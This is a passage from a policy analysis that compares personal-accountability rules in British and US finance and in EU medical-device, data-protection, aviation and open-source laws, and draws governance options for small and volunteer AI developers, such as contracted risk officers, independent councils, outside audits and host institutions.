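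Approval also filters out some candidates. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone. Some firms probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, though others may have changed their plans.

Other figures suggest that firms rarely discipline their leaders under the rules. There were around 7,850 senior management positions, and in about four and a half years firms notified the PRA 16 times that they had taken action against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA called the number modest. Firms did cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the rules on bonuses are older than the regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had added anything.

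Penalties are rarer still. Between March 2016 and September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to figures that the consultancy Bovill obtained under freedom of information law (MoneyAge, *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*). Most of the almost 50,000 firms covered had been in the regime for only nine months, which weakens critics' comparison of these figures with the number of firms. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, mostly under older standards.

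In 2018 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, became the first senior manager to be fined, paying £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Both his case and Abarca's rested on the conduct rules. By May 2026 the regulators had brought no cases under the duty of responsibility, and the public had seen no noticeable rise in action against individuals, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*.

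Penalties may be few because managers fear the regime and behave well, or because cases are too hard to prove. The available evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. It supports the narrower conclusion that the regime made it easier to find out who was responsible, but whether this prevented any harm is unknown.

### Why Britain is cutting the regime back

The British government wants to halve the regime's burden to make the financial industry more competitive. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which follows a 2025 consultation that received 58 responses, concludes that several of the legal requirements add paperwork without improving governance or conduct. Most respondents criticised the yearly certification of less senior staff, which some large firms have to do thousands of times. A minority warned that abolishing it could weaken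 accountability below the top level.

The first changes took effect in April 2026. They gave firms more time to report changes in responsibilities and raised many of the thresholds for the enhanced tier by 30%, according to the FCA (2026). In October the regulators proposed a second round, which depends on a bill now before Parliament and would take effect in the second half of 2027. The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes the main proposals:

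- Certification of less senior staff would end.
- Firms would keep their statements and maps up to date but would no longer send them in routinely.
- Where one person holds every senior function, the firm would not need a statement at all. The FCA expects this to help around 18,800 firms.
- For some posts, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval.
- The threshold for an enhanced asset manager would rise again, from £65 billion to £100 billion.

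The FCA puts the regime's cost at £434.5 million a year, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). That is about £3,100 for each of the 139,000 people covered. The proposals would cut this by about 53%, including £133 million a year from ending certification. The regulators accept that lighter rules may increase risk, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026).

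Chief executives, chief risk officers and board chairs would still need approval, while heads of internal audit and chairs of risk committees would not. All of them would remain personally liable. After ten years, then, the regulators think that personal duties for a small group at the top are worth the expense, but that yearly checks on a much larger group are not. An AI law that named dozens of people at each developer would probably repeat the more expensive part of the finance rules.

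### The executive's signature under Sarbanes-Oxley

The United States chose a different method after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must sign each quarterly and annual report and certify that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

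The word "knowingly" allows executives to defend themselves by saying they didn't know. In 2003 Richard Scrushy, of the hospital company HealthSouth, became the first chief executive charged in a case of this kind. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Ignorance is a weaker defence under the British test, because a manager who didn't know may still have failed to take reasonable steps to find out.

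In the summer of 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no effect on share prices or trading, whether or not a company certified on time. Investors seem to have learned little from the certifications, perhaps because they already knew which companies to distrust.

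Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the act passed in 2002, companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research to meet a profit target. The study can't isolate the effect of the signature requirement, because the scandals also made companies more careful. But an AI developer might react similarly. If its chief executive had to certify the results of five safety tests, staff would have a reason to train models for those tests and neglect a sixth.

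### Excusing small companies from the outside audit

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires management to assess the company's financial controls every year and an outside auditor to give a separate opinion on them. Small companies must still make the assessment but are exempt from the auditor's opinion. The exemption originally covered companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. In 2020 the SEC extended it to companies with less than $100 million in revenue and less than $700 million of publicly held shares. A listed laboratory with no sales and $600 million of publicly held shares would qualify, for much the same reason that a rich laboratory can be an SME in the EU.

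Researchers have used the size limit to study what the rules cost and achieve, with conflicting results. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of the $75 million line in the rules' first years. The requirements made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but on balance they reduced the market value of small firms. Compliance was unusually expensive in those years, before the accounting watchdog replaced its auditing standard in 2007 with one that let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks.

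The exemption looks worse in the following years. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. It also estimates that some of them together lost $719 million in later earnings because they had weak controls that they failed to disclose or fix. The estimate of lost earnings depends heavily on the model behind it, because nobody reported these weaknesses. The US Government Accountability Office also found in 2013 that exempt companies corrected published accounts more often than others, although small companies may make more mistakes for other reasons.

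The outside opinion no longer seems prohibitively expensive. In 2025 the same office reported that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. A similar sum would be small for a frontier AI developer, though a safety audit may well cost more than an audit of accounts.

A size limit can also make companies stay small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* that companies near the limit invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in public hands. A laboratory could similarly stay under a headcount limit by hiring contractors.

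### Proposals for AI developers

Most proposals for AI borrow only one part of these systems. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required a signed yearly statement resembling those under Sarbanes-Oxley. Earlier versions of the bill treated a false statement as perjury, but legislators removed that provision before the final vote. In Britain, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 and again in 2025 that would require any business developing or using AI to designate an AI officer. The bill has no equivalent of the reasonable-steps duty, and it would apply to a small business that uses a chatbot as well as to a frontier laboratory.

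British financial regulators asked whether banks' use of AI needed its own prescribed responsibility, and most feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Managers already answer for the activities in which a bank uses AI. That argument doesn't cover the model's developer, which is usually outside the regime.

Other reformers would make the company liable instead of its executives. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, under which a frontier developer pays even if nobody can show its model was defective. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) base their approach to safety documentation and accountability on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

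A company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns, so liability doesn't deter it enough from risking the worst outcomes. A proposal on Lawfare calls this the "judgment-proof problem" and would make frontier developers share the remaining liability. Personal accountability also strengthens deterrence, because executives fear a ban from the industry whether or not the company survives. But it doesn't compensate victims, since no executive could pay for a catastrophe either. The two approaches would work best together, with the company paying for the harm and executives being held personally accountable for carelessness.

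Under a full copy of the British regime, company A, which has 2,000 people, would need approval for its chief executive, head of research and chief risk officer, and each would have a statement of responsibilities. If A's model then helped someone attack a hospital, the regulator would have to prove that A had broken a rule, that the head of research was responsible for the tests, and that a reasonable head of research would have tested more. At B, the start-up of 40, one founder could be the only approved manager. It would then be clear who was responsible, but the founder would still have no one to check their work. At C, a doctoral student might need a regulator's approval before coordinating a release, and most would probably give up.

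### Where the comparison with finance fails

A bank can't operate without a licence, so its regulator can refuse to approve a manager before anything goes wrong. AI developers generally need no licence. The EU's AI Office doesn't approve executives, and the AI Act's fines apply to the provider. In the United States, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, the government has something like a licensing power without the published standards that would let an executive know what counts as reasonable.

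Finance also has better measures than frontier AI does. An executive who signs the accounts can compare them with accounting standards, and a bank's risk officer can compare its capital with a legal minimum. There is dispute over how to identify and measure the risks of frontier AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's (2026) review of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules found that policymakers still had to build most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions. A chief executive therefore can't honestly certify that a model is safe. They could certify as fact that the company ran the tests in its framework, that the results are complete, and that the report includes everyone who objected to the release.

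The third difference is who suffers. False accounts mainly hurt shareholders, who can sue and who elect the board. The victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen may have no connection with the developer and may never learn which model was involved. The difference is partly one of degree, because the banks of 2008 also hurt many people who owned no bank shares. Banks also produce a steady supply of small cases, such as complaints about bad advice, from which regulators learn what reasonable managers do. AI developers may have few such cases before a serious one. The fine for the TSB failure came five years after the event, and several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

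Personal liability might also make scarce experts harder to recruit. Most firms told the PRA that they could still find the people they needed, but some had trouble hiring from information technology and digital services. Several firms told HM Treasury that the regime deters international candidates, particularly Americans. Those firms were also asking for lighter rules, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, AI developers recruit from these same groups, and the people best able to judge a model's risks can usually find jobs without personal liability.

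The least demanding part of the British regime requires no new law. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, said in 2018 that his supervisors would ask which senior manager was "on the hook" for each priority. Every signatory already tells the AI Office who holds which responsibility. When the Office next requests information about a safety problem, it could ask who is responsible for fixing it and by what date, then ask that person the same question a few months later.

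## Substitutes for a board or a full-time officer

British finance rules let a very small firm operate with one senior manager, but they don't require a colleague who could object to that manager's decisions. European laws on medical devices, personal data, aviation and open-source software address this problem differently. Depending on the field, a firm may hire its checker from outside, share one with other firms, or give one person two posts, and a volunteer project may rely on a host organisation. These laws were not designed for AI models, but organisations B and C could copy much from them.

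### An expert on call

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This person makes sure that the firm checks each device before releasing it, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors devices already in use and reports serious incidents. Candidates need four years of experience in the field, or one year and a relevant degree. Under Article 15, micro and small firms don't have to employ such a person if they have one "permanently and continuously at their disposal". A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of at most €10 million, so a well-funded laboratory without sales could also qualify.

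European Commission guidance allows these firms to subcontract the role if the contract ensures that the expert is continuously available. If the firm is in the EU, the expert should be there too. *Manufacturers who need to appoint a person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC)*, from the British standards body BSI, suggests, for example, that the firm could hire a deputy or that the expert could promise to tell the firm before being out of contact for more than two business days. An AI developer would need stricter terms, because the EU Code gives it only two days to report the most urgent incidents.

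The expert has to make sure the checks happen but has no express power to stop a sale. Legal responsibility for the devices stays with top management and ultimately the chief executive, according to the training firm Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 15 regulatory compliance person responsible*. A device firm may not disadvantage the expert for doing the job properly, even if the expert is not an employee. In Germany, a firm with no qualified expert available can be fined up to €30,000, according to the consultancy Johner Institute.

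There is also a limit on how many roles one expert can fill. A manufacturer outside the EU needs an authorised representative inside it, and each must have an expert. BSI's *Does your person responsible for regulatory compliance meet the required criteria?* explains that the two can't use the same person, because the representative is supposed to add a second level of scrutiny. The same reasoning applies to B. If it hires a consultant to monitor the research founder and then asks the same consultant to audit the monitoring, the audit won't provide a second opinion.

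Article 15 has applied since 2021, and many consultancies now offer the service, so small firms can evidently fill the post. We can't infer from this whether outside experts catch as many faults as employees do.

### A shared officer

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, including public authorities and any organisation whose core work involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Article 37 lets a group of companies share one officer if every site can easily reach that person, and several public bodies may share one too. The officer can be an employee or a contractor. Organisations of any size may use these options, whereas the medical device rule sets a size limit.

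The officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator, but can't forbid anything. The organisation remains liable for breaches. The officer still has strong protection, because the organisation may not give instructions on how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

A data protection officer may have other duties as long as these don't conflict with the role. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the officer can't also decide why and how the organisation uses personal data. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority fined a subsidiary of an online retail group €525,000 because its officer also ran two companies that processed data for it, and so was checking his own decisions. B's research founder would also be checking their own decisions if they monitored their own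 research. The Code probably allows this.

There is more evidence on data protection officers than on medical device experts. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, published the results of an inquiry with more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the necessary skills and received no instructions on how to do their job. But the authorities found that some officers lacked time and resources, and some had no regular access to top management. The replies are self-reports to regulators, so the actual situation is probably somewhat worse.

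### One person in two posts

An airline or air-taxi company in the EU must have an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the company can pay for everything the safety rules require. It also needs people to run flight operations, crew training, ground operations and aircraft upkeep. At a small company, one person may hold several of these posts and be the accountable manager as well. Under guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, this depends on whether the person is competent in every post and has enough time for all of them.

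The accountable manager may also monitor the company's compliance with the rules, but only if the company is simple enough and the manager has shown the necessary competence. A company with more than 20 full-time staff normally counts as too complex. Even at the smallest company, nobody may audit work they are responsible for. Small aircraft maintenance firms may hire an outsider for these audits.

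With 40 staff, B would be too big for this concession. The EU Code is much more lenient, because its lighter monitoring rule covers firms with up to 749 staff and has no explicit test of competence or available time. Aviation authorities also inspect a company's arrangements before they let it fly. The company remains liable as the certificate holder, and its accountable manager answers to the authority for the company's compliance.

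It is hard to tell whether combining the posts makes flying more dangerous. Small operators tend to have more accidents than airlines, but they also fly smaller aircraft into more difficult places.

### A host with limited duties

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, covers projects much like C. In these projects, volunteers write free software that nobody sells but that thousands of companies build into their products. The companies are manufacturers and carry the full duties. For the free software, the Act created the role of open-source software steward, a legal person that gives a project sustained support and keeps it viable without being its manufacturer. The role applies only to software intended for commercial use, for instance as a component.

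Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists a steward's duties:

- Write a cybersecurity policy that encourages the developers to build secure software and handle vulnerabilities well.
- Cooperate with the authorities at their request, and show them the policy.
- Report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, to the extent that the steward is involved in developing the software.
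- Report severe incidents that affect the systems the steward provides for development.

Most of this takes few resources. The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, a software security foundation, translates the first duty into a public policy, a process for reporting vulnerabilities and a single point of contact. The steward doesn't have to control the project, since its policy only has to "foster" good practice. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Commission guidance of July 2026 assigns responsibility for software to whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases, not to people who only contribute code.

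Authorities can't fine a steward for any breach of the Act. Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024) includes a recital under which governments should not impose other financial penalties on stewards either. The exemption originally referred, by mistake, only to paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article, which left out the largest fines, in paragraph 2, of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. Those fines apply, among other things, to failures to report exploited vulnerabilities, which is one of a steward's duties. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended the exemption to paragraphs 2 to 9. An authority that finds a steward in breach must still make the steward correct the problem.

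Bursell (2025), in *OSS and the CRA*, suggests that individuals can be stewards, but Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that only legal persons can. A project like C, which has no legal personality, would therefore need a host. The host could be a company, but Fermigier found that the language versions of the Act differ on whether a company that also sells software can be a steward. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that manufactures something else. The French text says other than *the* manufacturer, which excludes only the maker of the supported software. The Commission's guidance is more permissive than either, since it lets a company sell a paid edition and act as steward for the free edition of the same software. The guidance isn't binding, and the Commission can change it.

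How much a host must report depends on what it does for the project. Open-source organisations have been working out these duties in a shared white paper. Rico's *Update to the Stewards white paper* summarises the second version, which distinguishes hosts that give non-technical help, hosts that run the project's computer systems and hosts whose engineers work on the software. A university that only handled C's donations would therefore have less to report than one that ran C's servers.

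There is no evidence yet on whether stewardship works, because the duties don't apply until 11 December 2027, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). Money is a problem too. In *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026), open-source organisations argued that Article 25 of the Act could bring in long-term funding through voluntary certificates about a project's security. These would save manufacturers work and might persuade them to pay. Fermigier reported that by September there was still no system for issuing the certificates, and it was undecided who would pay the maintainers.

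### Where the options for AI providers come from

The AI Act does not provide for a steward, an expert on call or a shared officer. Some substitutes have been proposed for AI developers, while others are only inferences from the four laws above.

The best-supported option is an independent council, because the Code accepts one in place of a board committee. The Code doesn't define "suitable independent body", but the glossary on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines "independent external" for other purposes. A person or organisation meets that definition if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. B and C could use this definition to test council members. It would rule out B's investors and anyone who lives mainly on fees from B.

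Technology companies have tried advisory councils, with mixed results. Google announced an outside council on AI in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after staff protested against some of the members. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board that voted in 2022 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. The company soon announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had some influence, but mainly through the embarrassment its members could cause by resigning. A little-known volunteer project would be harder to influence this way.

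A host foundation or university could also become the legal provider of C's model. The AI Act permits this, but treating it as a standard solution for volunteer projects is an inference from the Cyber Resilience Act. It would burden the host much more than stewardship does, because a provider must meet all the AI Act's duties and has no protection from fines. The advantage is that a foundation normally has the executives that the Code assumes and C lacks.

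Hugging Face's 2024 call for joint research into risks comes closest to a proposal for pooled reviewers, but it did not cover approving particular models. The idea that several developers could share a risk officer is inferred from data protection law, and the idea that a developer could hire one on contract is inferred from both that law and the medical device rules.

Sharing an officer would be more awkward for AI developers than for the public bodies that share a data protection officer. An officer who worked for two competing start-ups would know both firms' unreleased models and release dates. The start-ups would need strict confidentiality terms and probably advice on competition law. Universities that don't compete commercially could share an officer more easily.

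The Code doesn't settle whether an outside firm alone would meet its condition for larger developers, and Schuett recommends outside audits only as a complement to internal audit. The case for replacing internal audit with outside audit is therefore an inference, mainly from small aviation firms.

The last option is to tell the regulator early. The Commission's 2025 guidelines encourage developers to stay in informal contact with the AI Office while they train a model with systemic risk. The Code also lets a signatory send its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report immediately and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. This gives a small team more time, but the model may already be on sale when the Office reads the full report. Neither document describes early contact as a substitute for a board or full-time officer, so this is also an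 inference.

The AI Office could borrow another idea from the Cyber Resilience Act. Small manufacturers have to send a first warning within 24 hours, but authorities can't fine them for missing that deadline. A similar rule for AI incidents would encourage a project like C to report an incident even after it has missed the deadline.

### The options at B and C

The costs in the table are rough estimates. They assume $2,000 a day for outside specialists, ten days a year for each council member, 100 days for an audit, and the $250,000 a year used earlier for a full-time risk officer.

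| Option | Responsibility it fills | Cost for B | Cost for C | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of three outsiders | Oversight | $60,000 a year | The members' unpaid time | Can only advise, unless it has a veto |
| Host as legal provider (inference) | All four at C, through the host's managers and board | Not needed, since B is a company | Staff time, insurance and legal advice, mostly paid by the host | May refuse, or may agree without looking closely |
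| Risk officer on contract, two days a week (inference) | Support and monitoring | $100,000 a year | The same, so only with a grant | The client can end the contract |
| Risk officer shared by five developers (inference) | Support and monitoring | $50,000 a year | Little, if a university already employs the officer | One day a week for each developer, and access to rivals' secrets |
| Pooled reviewers (Hugging Face's idea, extended to single models) | Part of assurance | A membership fee | Unpaid time, or public money | Nobody runs such a pool for C to join |
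| Outside audit instead of internal audit (inference) | Assurance | $200,000 for each major model | Unaffordable, unless academics do it for free | Covers one point in time |
| Early notice to the AI Office (as a substitute, an inference) | None, but adds a reader | A few days of staff time | A few days of volunteers' time | The Office may be too busy to respond |

None of the options replaces or should replace risk ownership at B. The owner has to be able to change the training run or add safeguards, so an outsider who didn't run the research could only take the blame. B already has a suitable owner in its research founder.

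B's best combination is probably the contracted officer and the outside audit, both reporting to the outside director. Together they cost about $300,000 in a year with one major release, or roughly 2% of the cost of a final training run at the EU threshold. The council would add $60,000 and matters most if B is a GmbH without a supervisory body. If B already has a capable outside director, it would do better to spend that money on more days for the officer.

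One legal complication is that the Code assigns the monitoring task to a member of the executive management, even in small firms, and a consultant isn't one. The business founder could keep the formal responsibility while the consultant does the technical work and signs a separate assessment that goes straight to the outside director. Or B could appoint the consultant as a part-time managing director, since the Code doesn't require the post to be full-time. That would meet the condition more clearly, but few consultants would accept a managing director's legal duties for two days' pay a week.

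C needs a host more than another reviewer. Suppose a university agrees to become the provider for C's next model. It names one of its managers as the risk owner and another as the monitor, and stores the only complete copy of the weights on its own servers. The three outside researchers read the test results and send their opinion to both the university and C. The university then decides whether to upload the model. C's members can no longer publish whenever they like, but the university is now responsible for the release and able to stop it.

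If C can't find a host, the council still helps. It provides a second opinion at no cost, although the volunteers can ignore it.

### Can outsiders know enough?

The most serious objection to a contracted officer is that an outsider misses a lot. An employee might hear at lunch that a biology test crashed halfway through and that someone filled in the missing scores by hand, while a consultant sees only the finished table. The objection applies even more to a council that meets a few times a year.

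Better access solves part of the problem. The Code's appendix on testing lists what evaluation teams should receive, including past test results, relevant training data as appropriate, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. B could write the same list into its officer's contract and add the right to attend research meetings and speak privately with any member of staff. The officer should also be able to repeat a test without asking the research founder for computing power.

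Employees in a separate risk department have the same problem to a lesser degree. The outsider also has some strengths, such as knowing how other developers run the same tests. At a firm of 40 people who all own shares and want the launch to go ahead, that experience may well be more useful than what insiders learn from informal conversation. However, a council adds very little if all its papers come from the research founder.

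### Can a hired officer say no to the client?

An officer hired on contract who blocks a release may not be hired again. Reviewers who depend on fees have failed before. In 2009, US investigators sent a made-up, dangerous medical study to three commercial ethics boards, which charge fees to review research on human subjects. Two rejected it, and the third approved it.

The best evidence on how to make auditors more reliable comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment there, published in 2013, that assigned some factories an auditor at random. A common fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a reading met the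 legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't be sure which mattered most.

B could let the outside director choose the officer and the auditor from several candidates, since it can't assign itself an auditor at random. It could also pay for a full year in advance and require the director's consent to end either contract early. Another option is to copy data protection law's ban on dismissing officers for doing their job. The ban would be easier to enforce if the officer had a fixed-term contract, because a client can let a monthly contract lapse without giving a reason.

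Even with these measures, the officer is not fully independent, because B still provides the money. A shared fund would allow more independence if several developers paid into it and someone else assigned the reviewers. Insurers, investors or the AI Office could run such a fund, though this too is an inference from the Gujarat evidence, not an existing scheme.

### Why would a host accept the liability?

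A university's lawyer might reasonably advise it against becoming the provider, because it could be fined up to €15 million over a model that earns it nothing and was trained by people it doesn't employ. Hosts can also refuse to become stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act. Bursell expects only some open-source projects to have a steward and notes that leading a project doesn't automatically make someone its steward.

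That Act makes the role more attractive by exempting those who take it on from fines, but copying the exemption into the AI Act would be risky for models with systemic risk. When a free software component is faulty, the manufacturer that sells the finished product must still fix the problem and can be fined. If someone uses C's model to help make a pathogen, there may be no such company, and exempting the host would then leave nobody with a financial reason to be careful.

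A narrower exemption would make more sense. The law could protect a non-profit host from fines as long as it had the power to hold back the release, arranged an independent review and acted on any warnings. The host would keep this protection if it and the reviewers all made an honest mistake. This exemption would require a change to the AI Act, and it is an inference from the steward rules, not a proposal before lawmakers.

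A host can limit its exposure without new legislation by accepting one model at a time and taking out insurance. Universities already do something similar when they sponsor clinical trials, which means taking legal responsibility for experiments on patients. But insurers have decades of data on clinical trials and almost none on the harm done by published models, so a policy could be expensive or exclude the worst cases.

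The host might also stop supporting the project, and under OpenSSF's playbook a steward that does so may no longer be its steward. A host that became the provider of C's model shouldn't be able to give up that role so easily, because copies of the weights will remain in use for years. The agreement should specify who keeps the records and answers incident reports if the host closes or withdraws its support.

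Some hosts will still refuse. This hardly matters for most of C's models, because they are far too small to pose a systemic risk. If C ever trains a model that does pose one, and several universities refuse to host it after reading the test results, C should treat that as a reason not to publish the weights.
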